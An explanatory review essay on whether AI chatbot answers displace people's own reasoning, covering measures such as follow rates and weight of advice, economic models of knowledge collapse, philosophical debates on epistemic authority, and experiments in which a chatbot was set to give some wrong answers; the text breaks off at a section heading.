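# Do AI Answers Crowd Out People's Own Thinking? The Evidence and What It Means for AI Alignment

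## What it means for an AI answer to crowd out thinking, and how it is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer most questions within seconds and in fluent prose. Psychologists, education researchers and computer scientists have begun to ask whether people think less for themselves when these answers are available, and whether they lose anything as a result. This is hard to test because thinking produces little observable evidence.

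Psychologists have used this puzzle for two decades: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? A woman types this into a chatbot, reads "5 cents" and writes it down. The answer is right, and she could have found it with a line of algebra, but we can't tell from what she wrote whether the chatbot replaced any of her thinking. She may have been about to write 10 cents, the answer that tends to spring to mind. In that case the chatbot spared her an error but replaced no thinking, because she wasn't going to do any. She may have known the puzzle already. She may have added 5 cents to $1.05 in her head and accepted the answer because the sum was right. Or she may have been ready to do the algebra and stopped when she saw the answer, which is the only one of these cases where she clearly lost any thinking.

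Deliberation here means making an effort to weigh reasons or work through a problem before settling on an answer. An AI answer crowds out deliberation when its availability makes a person deliberate less than they would have without it.

A person can't answer the same question for the first time both with and without AI advice, so researchers need a stand-in for the answer she would have given without it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses both the person's own answer before she sees the advice and the answers of a control group that never sees the AI. It measures how many people in the control group disagree with the AI, then calculates how much of that disagreement the advice removes. If 60% of the control group disagree with the AI and only 30% of the advised group do, the advice has removed half the disagreement.

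Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer probably understates crowding out, because they have already done the thinking that a ready answer might have prevented. Using a control group avoids this problem but gives only an average, so it cannot show which people stopped thinking.

### Why following the AI proves little

The most common statistic in this field is the follow rate, the share of cases in which a person who has seen the AI's answer adopts it. The override rate is the share in which the person rejects it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) found that people who consulted an AI followed it about four times in five even when it was wrong. But the wrong answers in that experiment were tempting ones, like "10 cents" in the bat-and-ball problem, which many people give unaided, so some of those who followed the AI may have given the same answer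 without it.

A more basic difficulty is that following AI advice is usually rational. If the advice is good, a person who takes it and saves the effort may have divided the labour well. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) puts this difficulty at the centre of its design.

Many researchers therefore prefer to measure appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This measure can also mislead, because it rises when people simply agree more often with an AI that is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time, appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% to 66.9% as the interface showed people more about the advice. For each percentage point people gained in following correct advice, they lost 0.88 points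 in overriding wrong advice. The loss would have been exactly one point if they had agreed with the AI more often whether or not it was right. People therefore became slightly better at telling good advice from bad, but most of the improvement came from agreeing with the AI more often.

### Fast and slow thinking

Much of this research draws on dual-process theory, which separates fast, nearly effortless intuition ("System 1") from slow, effortful deliberation ("System 2"). On the traditional account, System 1 answers the bat-and-ball problem with "10 cents", and a person reaches the correct answer, 5 cents, only by using System 2 to correct that intuition. Shaw and Nave add a System 3, which is reasoning done outside the brain by an AI. It can support the other two systems or replace them.

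The two-system picture has serious critics. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, reviewed experiments in which people answer a problem twice, first immediately, typically against a deadline or while holding something else in memory, and then with unlimited time. People who end up right are often right the first time. If correct answers required deliberation, most of them would start out wrong. In one of the largest studies he cites, restricting deliberation on a wide range of classic problems lowered accuracy only from 62% to 52%. De Neys accepts that deliberation sometimes corrects a wrong intuition, but he thinks this is the exception. He also points out that the theory contains no threshold, in seconds or in mental load, separating intuition from deliberation.

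Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) made a sharper attack in *The Insidious Number Two*. They argue that nobody has shown that the supposed marks of deliberate thought (conscious, intentional, controllable and inefficient) occur together, so psychologists should stop dividing thinking into two types. Pennycook and colleagues, who defend the theory, replied that it needs only one defining feature and that current theorists have dropped the long list. Evans and Stanovich had earlier made a related complaint in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, that critics attack a generic theory instead of any particular one. Melnikoff and Bargh answered Pennycook and colleagues that a defining feature can't be used to predict anything if no other features go with it.

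The dispute is unresolved, but both camps agree on the most important point for measurement, that researchers should not assume speed, effort and the other features always occur together. People can reason quickly or reach a correct answer without reasoning. If the woman with the puzzle had a correct hunch and the chatbot talked her out of it, she would have lost a right answer but little deliberation.

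### Offloading, automation bias and surrender

Writers on AI and thinking use several terms for relying on a machine, and often blur them. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define offloading as physical action that reduces the mental demands of a task, such as setting a phone reminder or tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture. In the debate about AI, the word usually means, more narrowly, handing over part of a mental task while still directing and checking the work. For example, someone who writes out an equation herself and asks a chatbot only to solve it has offloaded the arithmetic.

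Automation bias is an older idea and concerns errors. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, describe two forms. A writer using a spell-checker commits an error of omission when she misses a misspelling because the software did not flag it, and an error of commission when she accepts a wrong correction. The review also covers complacency, which arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it.

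Cognitive surrender is Shaw and Nave's term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. Unlike automation bias, it does not require a mistake. A woman who copies down the correct answer, "5 cents", without looking at the reasoning has still surrendered. Shaw and Nave say that surrender need not be irrational, since deferring to a statistically better system can be the best available policy. Surrender also need not involve crowding out, because the AI's answer may replace only a guess.

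The distinction between offloading and surrender matters in arguments about education, where people often respond to worries about chatbots by pointing out that calculators once raised similar worries. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found shorter study times and weaker retained knowledge with generative AI, and argues that calculators, spreadsheets and search engines caused no such decline because they left the reasoning to the student. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Surrender would produce both results, but so would students merely practising less.

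### What can suffer

The most obvious loss is that the person reasons less about the task at hand. She weighs fewer considerations and catches fewer errors than she would have alone, though her result may still improve if the AI is good.

A different loss appears later, in a person's ability or willingness to reason without help. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) centers on the possibility that a system can improve what a person and an AI achieve together today while weakening what the person can do alone later. Similarly, in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish overreliance, a failure of judgment on a particular occasion, from overdependence, a lasting habit of substituting the machine's judgment for one's own. Either can occur without the other. The researchers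 are fairly unconcerned about the decline of mental arithmetic, because calculators rarely err and the skill is narrow. They worry more about critical reasoning, since people need it to evaluate the AI itself. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that evidence of this kind of loss must come from following people over time, because observing someone delegate a task once cannot show whether the delegation harms her.

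Belief revision is how people change the strength of their beliefs in response to evidence or advice. It can go wrong independently of how hard they think. A person may think hard about an AI's argument and end up far too convinced by it, or barely think and still give a reliable source about the weight it deserves.

This matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, because two of its approaches rely on human judgment. One is scalable oversight, which lets people judge AI work they could not assess alone, usually with help from another AI. If the person just adopts the other AI's verdict, they add nothing to the check. Ibrahim and colleagues expect errors to become harder to spot as AI systems improve and their output becomes more convincing.

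Preference learning trains an AI to infer what people want from their choices or ratings. Hasty ratings can teach it the wrong thing. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that human raters often prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct.

### First answer, advice, final answer

The standard experiment, which psychologists call the judge-advisor design, comes from research on how people use advice from other people. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) is a typical recent example, with 455 participants and eight decisions about personal finance. A participant reads a scenario, picks one of four or five options and rates her confidence from 0 to 100. After reading the AI's advice, she sees the scenario again with her first choice already filled in, and either keeps it or changes it. The researchers score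 acceptance as 1 if she switches to the AI's option and 0 otherwise.

Among participants who received advice on every question, those who rated themselves financially expert switched 38.2% of the time in the final two decisions, compared with 73.4% for everyone else. The advice was always sound, but some participants who didn't switch lost nothing, because each scenario had two good options and the AI recommended the other if a participant had already chosen one. The experts' lower rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean they ignored help they needed, and low acceptance rates should be interpreted as carefully as high ones.

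Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 of them collected a first answer before showing the advice. The value of doing so is that the researcher can sort cases by whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were each right or wrong. When the first answer and the advice agree, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance at all. The disagreements carry the information, and researchers usually boil them down to two ratios:

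- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the person kept her answer, out of those where she was right at first and the AI was wrong.
- *Relative AI-reliance* is the share in which she switched to the AI's answer, out of those where she was wrong at first and the AI was right.

Suppose a person is right and the AI wrong on 20 questions, and she keeps her answer on 15 of them. Her relative self-reliance is 0.75. The other five are displaced answers, meaning correct answers she would have given alone but dropped after seeing the AI's wrong ones. Suppose also that she is wrong and the AI right on 30 questions, and she switches to the AI's answer on 24. Her relative AI-reliance is 0.8. The share of all these disagreements on which she switched, 29 out of 50, is a cruder statistic because it mixes the 24 improvements with the five losses.

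### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way. Weight of advice measures how far:

**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)**

A man guesses that a jar holds 40 coins. The AI suggests 80, and he settles on 60. He has moved 20 of a possible 40 coins toward the AI's answer, so the weight he gave the advice is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means he ignored the advice, and 1 means he adopted it.

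Whether 0.5 is a good weight depends on how good the advice is. If the jar holds 80 coins he should have gone all the way, and if it holds 40 he should have stayed put. He cannot know that in advance, but he can ask how accurate the adviser tends to be compared with himself. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) sets out the usual rule. Let *r* be the precision of the advice relative to one's own estimate, where a source with less scatter in its errors has more precision. The weight is then *r* ÷ (1 + *r*). With an adviser exactly as precise as himself, *r* is 1 and the man should indeed move halfway. If the AI is three times as precise, the right weight is 0.75 and the right final answer is 70. If it is a third as precise, he should stop at 50. (This assumes that the two sources err independently, which is doubtful if the man learned what he knows from the same web pages as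 the AI.)

The weight is negative when a person moves away from the advice and above 1 when they overshoot it. It is also unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. For example, a first estimate of 40, advice of 41 and a final answer of 43 produce a weight of 3. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way toward advice from other people, which is less than accuracy would warrant. A higher weight for AI advice could therefore mean that people are giving up their own judgment, or that they are becoming less stubborn, which would be an improvement. The weight also doesn't measure how much someone thought, since the man who reached 60 may have recounted a layer of coins or just picked the midpoint.

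### The other measures

Each measure in use catches something different, and none of them observes deliberation directly.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | How long a person stays on a task | Whether she was thinking; AI also saves typing and searching |
| Checking of sources | Whether she opens links or asks follow-up questions | Checks in her head or on another device |
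| Override rate | How often she rejects the AI's answer | Scrutiny that ended in agreement; whether she was right to reject it |
| Weight of advice | How far she moves towards the advice | The quality of the advice and her reasons for moving |
| Suspending judgment | Whether she declines to answer because she does not know enough | How she reasoned on the questions she did answer |
| Calibration | The match between confidence and correctness | How she reached the answer |
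| Scored essays and recall | The quality of a written argument; what she remembers of the material | How much of an AI-assisted essay is her own |
| Unaided tests | What she can do once the AI is gone | What she did while she had it |
| Brain recordings | Changes in brain activity during the task | Whether less activity means less reasoning or less wasted effort |
| Self-report | How she sees her own effort and ability | Whatever she misremembers or never noticed |

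Data on whether people check sources is most useful in combination with other data. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a person who nearly always follows the AI and rarely opens a link may be over-relying on it, even if her results look fine. Without data on source checking, even a decision to reject the AI's answer is hard to interpret. Marcoccia and colleagues did not log whether participants who rejected the AI's answer had looked the matter up elsewhere, so they cannot say whether those participants relied on their own reasoning or on a search.

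A newer measure is how often people suspend judgment, which shows whether they still notice that they do not know. Marcoccia and colleagues asked about obscure visual details in films, chosen so that the AI would almost always be wrong. They counted blanks and "I don't know" as suspension, and counted a hesitant "green?" as an answer. In their first experiment, people without AI suspended judgment on 36% of questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. Because the AI was nearly always wrong, sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain this drop. But the design also means nobody yet knows whether the drop is as steep with an AI that is usually right, where fewer "I don't know" answers might be desirable.

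A later experiment in the same series also measured calibration by asking participants how confident they were. Without AI or any payment for accuracy, their confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100, close to the 28% of questions they got right. With AI, their confidence averaged 75.9 and they got 10% right. The confidence ratings show that participants felt much surer when they took bad advice, which a follow rate alone would have missed.

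For open-ended work, researchers can score an essay. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) have people write an essay arguing for a decision based on several conflicting documents, and also test their recall of the documents. They prefer this exercise to standardised tests, which tend to reveal that there is a flaw to find. Testing recall as well is useful because a chatbot can improve the prose without the writer remembering any of the material.

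Unaided tests, which people take after the AI has been removed, come closest to measuring lasting loss. But they cannot separate ability from motivation, because someone who gives up early may get the same score as someone who no longer knows how to do the task. Brain recordings have so far contributed little. Marcoccia and colleagues cite neural evidence that AI assistance alters people's mental activity during a task, but this does not show that people have lost the ability to reason. Self-report is the easiest evidence to gather and perhaps the weakest. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings of their own critical thinking barely varied between conditions, even where their essay scores did.

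Most of these tools assume that the AI gives one recommendation at one moment, which is rarely how a chatbot conversation works. Ibrahim and colleagues give the case of a user who accepts a chatbot's argument for option A and then picks option B, which leaves it unclear whether she relied on the chatbot. In a long exchange, the AI may also have shaped how she framed the question before she had any answer to revise. They suggest comparing a user's drafts with the final text, tracking the AI's influence turn by turn, and checking days or weeks later whether she achieved her goal.

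## Theory: when relying on an answer is reasonable and what it can cost

A simplified model with one person and one question shows when people can let an AI replace some of their thinking and lose nothing by it. Suppose a woman wants to estimate next winter's heating bill. She has a rough idea already, she can ask an AI, and she can sit down with her old bills and work it out. The precision of each source is the inverse of its error variance (the average squared size of its errors). Call the precision of what she already knows *p*, that of the AI's answer *a*, and the precision she adds by her own effort *e*, at a cost of *c* per unit. If the sources err independently and she weights each by its precision, the precisions add up and her expected squared error is 1 ÷ (*p* + *a* + *e*). She wants the level of effort that makes error and effort together cost as little as possible, so she minimises

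**1 ÷ (p + a + e) + c × e**

A little more effort reduces the error at a rate of 1 ÷ (*p* + *a* + *e*)², so she should keep going until that rate has fallen to *c*. This happens at

**e = 1 ÷ √c − p − a**

and if the result is negative she should do no work on the question at all.

If *c* is 0.01 and *p* is 1, she puts in 9 units of effort without AI and 3 with an AI of precision 6. Her total precision is 10 in both cases, so her expected squared error stays at 0.10 even though she does two-thirds less thinking. Her combined loss from error and effort falls from 0.19 to 0.13. A slightly better AI would only reduce her effort further. Her error starts to fall only once the AI's precision passes 9, and by then she has stopped working on the question.

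Now suppose she believes the AI's precision is 6 when it is really 1. She still puts in 3 units of effort and gives the AI's answer six-tenths of the weight, so her expected squared error rises to 0.40. Had she known the AI's true precision, she would have put in 8 units and kept her error at 0.10. With 3 units of effort but the correct weight on the AI's answer, her error would have been 0.20. Her mistaken trust therefore adds 0.30 to her error, a third of it from working too little and two-thirds from giving the AI's answer too much weight. Counting both error and effort, she ends up 0.25 worse off. If she instead takes the AI's precision for 1 when it is 6, she works more than she needs to but ends up only 0.04 worse off.

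*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes a version of this choice in which a person either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem herself. If she would be right 80% of the time and the AI 75%, it is still rational for her to accept the AI's answer whenever the extra five percentage points of accuracy are worth less to her than the effort of solving the problem. Her employer, or anyone else who is affected by the mistakes, might reasonably prefer that she solve it herself.

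### Individual savings and shared knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, add up precisions in the same way, and they agree that a person who cuts back her effort optimally is no worse off at the time. They are concerned about other people, who also gain knowledge from her effort. For example, an engineer tracks down a rare software bug to get her own system running again, but if she writes up what she found, many future developers benefit.

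In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge, such as this patient's symptoms. The two are complements, and context-specific knowledge is worth nothing on its own. Learning produces both. But each person adds too little to general knowledge for it to matter to her, so she makes an effort to learn only for the context-specific knowledge, which the AI supplies. General knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases and financial products appear, so people have to keep adding to it.

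A more precise AI therefore reduces effort, which shrinks the stock of general knowledge. A smaller stock makes context-specific knowledge less useful, so people have even less reason to make an effort. Whether the stock eventually falls to zero depends on the elasticity of effort, roughly the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%. If the elasticity is below 4, the stock shrinks as AI improves but always settles above zero. If it is above 4, a society that starts with too little general knowledge eventually loses all of it, and once the AI's precision passes a threshold, every society does. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse. People could still get excellent personal advice after a collapse, but without general knowledge it would be useless to them.

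Welfare rises and then falls as the AI gets more precise, whether the elasticity is above or below 4, because extra precision adds less when advice is already good, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm. The best precision is below the collapse threshold, but perhaps not far below it. Acemoglu and colleagues set the cost of effort at *e* to the power α, divided by α, which makes the elasticity 1 ÷ (α − 1). In a society that pools its knowledge very widely, the best precision approaches 1/α of the collapse threshold. Collapse requires an α below 1.25, so the best precision there would be more than 80% of the threshold.

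One of their remedies is to deliberately add noise to the AI's advice, which they call garbling. If general knowledge has run low, a regulator would first suppress the advice completely until people had rebuilt that knowledge, then allow advice up to a permanent cap. The other remedy is to get better at pooling the knowledge people produce, which raises welfare without any trade-off.

Garbling looks unworkable as policy. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that no developer wants to degrade its own product and that a general cap would need international agreement on something as hard to define as accuracy. They also object that the paper never measures the elasticity its whole result depends on. They expect it to be low among doctors and engineers, whose licences and reputations depend on keeping up their skills, and higher where nobody monitors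 effort. The best-known evidence for the mechanism is that questions on the programming site Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, but Kallel and El Louadi say programmers may simply have moved the same reasoning into private chats.

A more serious problem is the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures any biologist can use. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI-assisted and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model so that machines add a constant amount of new knowledge each period. The stock of general knowledge then never reaches zero, but it still falls as personal advice gets more precise. Kallel and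 El Louadi show that it can rise instead if the same progress that improves the advice also speeds up discovery, because the machines' contribution then grows along with the loss.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the people in the model are all alike and live for a single period, so generations never overlap. Real societies contain older experts, whom Robbins compares to the grandmothers in evolutionary accounts of human longevity. These experts preserve and pass on what they know, and AI does not weaken their reasons for doing so. Even a small, steady contribution from them would stop general knowledge from settling at zero. Robbins notes that the mathematics is the same as in the extension with machine-made knowledge. The limitation is also the same, because the experts limit how far knowledge falls but do not prevent the decline. The argument also depends on a continuing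 supply of experts, and AI may affect whether today's juniors become experts.

In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann and Akçay (2026) describe another way AI can make society worse off. In their model, the AI gets worse as its developers train new versions on the output of old ones. The harm to society depends on how badly the AI degrades and how strong people's incentives are to do the work without it.

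### Temptation

Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, model a junior researcher who may damage her own prospects. In each period she chooses between a short project with an immediate reward and a long one with a larger but later reward. While she is unskilled, she succeeds more often with AI, but she can become skilled only by working without it. If she has no trouble with self-control, having access to AI can't hurt her, because she can ignore it.

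Fudenberg and Levine then add a cost of resisting temptation, which grows with the square of the gap between the best immediate payoff available and the immediate payoff she chooses. AI raises the best immediate payoff, so it makes patience harder even if she never uses it. She may hand the long project to the AI, which they call blowing off, or give it up for a quick one done with AI, which they call discouragement. In both cases she stays unskilled. She may also switch to a quick project that she does herself, because the unused AI has made waiting harder, which they call reversal. She still learns, but she has abandoned the more valuable project.

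The fourth effect, encouragement, goes the other way. Suppose the short project is worth 1 and the long one 4, and the researcher succeeds half the time alone and 80% of the time with AI. Resisting the short project costs her 3.6 times the square of its expected payoff. Without AI, the long project is worth 2 to her on average, minus 0.9 for resisting the short one, which leaves 1.1. If she became skilled, she would always succeed, but the certain quick payoff would be so hard to resist that she would settle for short projects worth 1, so she is better off unskilled. With AI, the long project is worth 3.2 to her while unskilled, but resisting the short one costs 2.3, which leaves 0.9. Becoming skilled is now the better choice, and she makes it if she is patient enough. She ends up with more skill but lower welfare, because AI has reduced the value of staying unskilled from 1.1 to 0.9.

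This last result depends on the odd premise that getting good at a job makes its distractions harder to resist. The reversal depends on the cost rising with the square of the gap, and disappears if the cost is proportional to the gap. The model also leaves out AI tutoring, because using AI in it means handing over the whole task. Fudenberg and Levine cite Shaw and Nave's experiments on cognitive surrender to support treating AI as a temptation, but people who trust the AI too much would also follow its wrong answers. The distinction matters because accurate information about the AI's errors would help someone who trusts it too much, while someone who can't resist it may need the training rules and staged access that Fudenberg and Levine suggest.

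### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

The woman estimating her heating bill treats the AI's answer as one piece of evidence among several. Philosophers disagree about whether people should treat a more knowledgeable source this way. In *Epistemic Authority*, Linda Zagzebski argues that they should not. If I judge, after careful reflection, that I will do better by believing an authority than by working the matter out myself, then the authority's belief replaces my own reasons on that question. She compares this to a driver who accepts the law's authority and stops at a red light without weighing it against being late for work.

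The main argument for Zagzebski's view comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) sets it out before attacking it. Suppose an authority makes fewer mistakes than I do, and I give its verdicts extra weight but still sometimes overrule them. I make mistakes at the authority's rate where I end up agreeing with it, and at my own higher rate where I still disagree. I can match its record only by deferring every time. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and the subject has to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green on about three-quarters of trials and are right only 62.5% of the time.

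Both arguments assume that I have no useful information of my own. Raz states this condition openly, and the subjects in the light experiment have only the frequencies to go on. The woman with the heating bill has other information. If she adopted the answer of an AI with precision 6, her expected squared error would be 0.17, compared with 0.10 if she combined it with her own work. But combining only helps if she does it well. If she does no work and has only her rough idea, with its precision of 1, weighting the two correctly gives an error of 0.14, deferring completely gives 0.17, and averaging them equally gives 0.29. Complete deference is therefore a decent policy for someone who can't judge how much weight to give the AI's answer. This is a common problem, since even experts misweigh AI advice.

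Lackey objects that Zagzebski's test is too easy to pass. Someone raised among white supremacists may reflect as carefully as she can and still conclude that her community is the best guide, because the community supplied the beliefs she reflects with. Replacing one's own reasons with an authority's also removes the means of rejecting an absurd claim. If I accept my pastor as an authority on morals and he tells me that women are morally inferior to men, everything I know to the contrary no longer counts. Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisers, whose testimony we weigh with everything else we know. But her *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* rejects always adding an expert's advice to one's existing reasons as firmly as it rejects always replacing them.

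Zagzebski (2017), in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, answers that the replaced reasons "do not disappear and they are not ignored", because they still support beliefs on matters outside the authority's scope. She also says that we need to trust people outside our own community because some communities are biased. The first reply does not help the pastor's listener, because the pastor's claim falls within the scope the listener gave him. Hexsel defends a narrower version of the view, which allows rational disagreement with an authority in some cases.

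*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues that Zagzebski's view also has trouble with cases where a person and an authority agree. Suppose a woman has worked out by algebra that the ball costs 5 cents, and then sees that a chatbot gives the same answer. On Zagzebski's view, if the chatbot is an authority for her, she should believe the answer because the chatbot says so. She would then keep her answer but replace a reason she understands with one she doesn't.

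The two sides therefore have different standards of good belief revision. For Zagzebski, a person revises well if she first judges conscientiously that the source is more reliable than she is on this kind of question, and then adopts its belief outright. In that case, a weight of advice of 1 is right. For Lackey, a person revises well if the change fits all her evidence, including how reliable the source is and how plausible the particular claim is. A weight of 1 would then need a special explanation. A person who copies an answer without ever considering how reliable its source is meets neither standard.

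### Checking when errors are rare

A rational person checks less as the AI improves, so a better AI may save her time without making the finished work more accurate. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which each further minute is less likely to turn up an error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses the same relationship between checking time and detection in a model where the worker also chooses how much to hand over. In Lijo's worked example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and an error that slips through takes up ten hours of someone's time later. Checking is then worthwhile if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. If 10% do, the worker should spend about 12 minutes checking each draft, and if 1% do, less than a minute. Either way, errors get through in about 0.85% of drafts. Accuracy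 improves only once the AI's error rate falls below that threshold and the worker stops checking.

The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If a missed error wastes one hour instead of ten, checking saves time only when more than 10% of drafts are wrong.

Trusting the AI too much again loses more time than trusting it too little. A worker who believes the error rate is 1% when it is really 10% saves about 12 minutes per draft, but dealing with the extra errors turns that into an overall loss of 33.5 minutes. Underestimating the AI by the same factor loses 7 minutes. Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers. When a reviewer was told that the drafts contained a tenth of their actual errors, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and the share of briefs in which it missed a wrong figure rose from zero to 22.5%. The reviewer was following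 costs written into its prompt, so the result is weak evidence of how people behave.

A person can safely stop checking only if she knows that the error rate is below her threshold. In Lijo's example, this takes checking 352 drafts of the same kind and finding no errors. Relying on benchmark scores instead is risky, because a model can score well on single tries and still answer inconsistently. In mid-2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and grouped them into families of four close variants. The best five of the 18 models they tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on repeated tries and on all the variants in a family, the average for those five fell to 85.8%, and one of the other models scored only 18.6%.

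These error rates come from a test that is harder for AI than ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one model had already got wrong. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where giving the models more time to reason helped much less than it did on text. Someone who decides how much to check based on an average error rate of 3% could therefore check text too much and pictures too little. Asking a second AI to check helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes. A model can also fail on a close variant of a question it has just answered correctly, so a user who gets a right answer about one chart learns little about whether she needs to check the next.

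## Experiments with the AI answer available

To measure the harm from misplaced trust in an AI, Shaw and Nave deliberately made a chatbot give some wrong answers in three experiments with 1,372 people, counting a small extra online sample. Each participant had seven puzzles of the bat-and-ball kind, reworded so that people who knew the originals couldn't just recall the answers. Most participants also had the chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on the same screen, and could ask it as much as they liked or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some puzzles, picked at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, with a short, confident explanation either way. Participants then typed in whatever answer they chose.

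In the first experiment, 359 people solved puzzles in a university laboratory, 121 of them without a chatbot. Those 121 got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. The two chatbot averages include the many puzzles on which people never opened the chat.

| | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
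|---|---|---|
| Share of puzzles on which people consulted it | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Follow rate when they did | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Override rate when they did | 7.3% | 20.2% |
| Accuracy over all puzzles | 71.0% | 31.5% |

People overrode the chatbot nearly three times as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so at least some of them were checking its answers against their own reasoning.

Having the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people working alone. Some of this nearly 12-point increase was justified, because their accuracy over all the puzzles was about 51%, five points higher than without the chatbot. But confidence was not reliably lower among people who had seen more faulty answers. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after each puzzle, and they were as sure of their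 answers when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

### Counting the displaced answers

People followed the faulty advice 80% of the time, but that figure overstates the harm because the faulty answers were the tempting ones, and people working alone got more than half of their answers wrong.

The accuracy figures give a better estimate of the damage. The faulty chatbot lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, a fall of 14.3 points over all puzzles. If it had no effect on the puzzles where people didn't consult it, the whole fall must come from the 52.8% where they did:

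**14.3 ÷ 0.528 ≈ 27 displaced answers per 100 consultations**

In 100 consultations of the faulty chatbot, then, people adopted its wrong answer about 80 times. In about 27 of those cases they gave up a correct answer they would otherwise have given, and in the other 53 they would have been wrong anyway. (This split supposes that people who rejected the chatbot's answer did as well as they would have done alone.)

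Access to the chatbot was assigned at random, so the calculation doesn't require the people who consulted it to be typical. It does assume that access made no difference to people who didn't use the chatbot, which could be false. Someone who knows she can get help may put less effort into a puzzle even if she never asks for it. In the second experiment, people who used the chatbot at most once did about as well as people without access, which is mildly reassuring. But they chose to use it so little, so they may differ from other people in how well they solve puzzles. The figure of 27 is also a net loss, so if the chatbot's bad explanation occasionally led someone to a correct answer she would have missed, it displaced more than 27.

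A loss of 27 correct answers per 100 faulty consultations is heavy, though far below 80. People adopted the wrong answer in 80 of those 100 consultations, so they answered correctly in at most 20. Alone, they would have got at most 47 right, so consulting the chatbot made them lose well over half of their correct answers.

The correct chatbot added 25.2 points of accuracy, which by the same arithmetic is about 46 more correct answers per 100 consultations. Since the wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, a chatbot raises average accuracy as long as it is right more than 36% of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people with access to a chatbot do worse. Even a chatbot that was wrong half the time improved their average score, because the puzzles were hard and people made many mistakes on their own.

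These experiments do not measure deliberation directly. Shaw and Nave classify each case in which someone consulted the faulty chatbot by the answer the person gave. They count adopting the chatbot's answer as cognitive surrender, and rejecting it and getting the puzzle right as cognitive offloading. Across all three experiments, 73.2% of these cases counted as surrender and 19.7% as offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the faulty answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

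Participants' answers are not enough to establish that these labels fit. A woman who works through the chatbot's wrong explanation and finds it convincing has deliberated, but the researchers would count her as having surrendered. A man who solves the puzzle first, opens the chat out of curiosity and keeps his own answer has not offloaded anything. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave adds to the definition of surrender that people adopt the AI's decision "without recognizing the transfer has occurred". Follow rates and confidence ratings can't show whether that condition holds, because someone can knowingly copy an answer and feel sure of it.

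People who did well on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to follow the faulty chatbot, and those who said they enjoy effortful thinking opened the chat less often in the first experiment. Trust in AI was the strongest predictor of following bad advice in the pooled data, but participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so their trust may partly be a result of their behaviour. Someone who had just relied on a fluent chatbot without realising it was wrong would have had little reason to give it a low rating.

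### Time pressure, money and feedback

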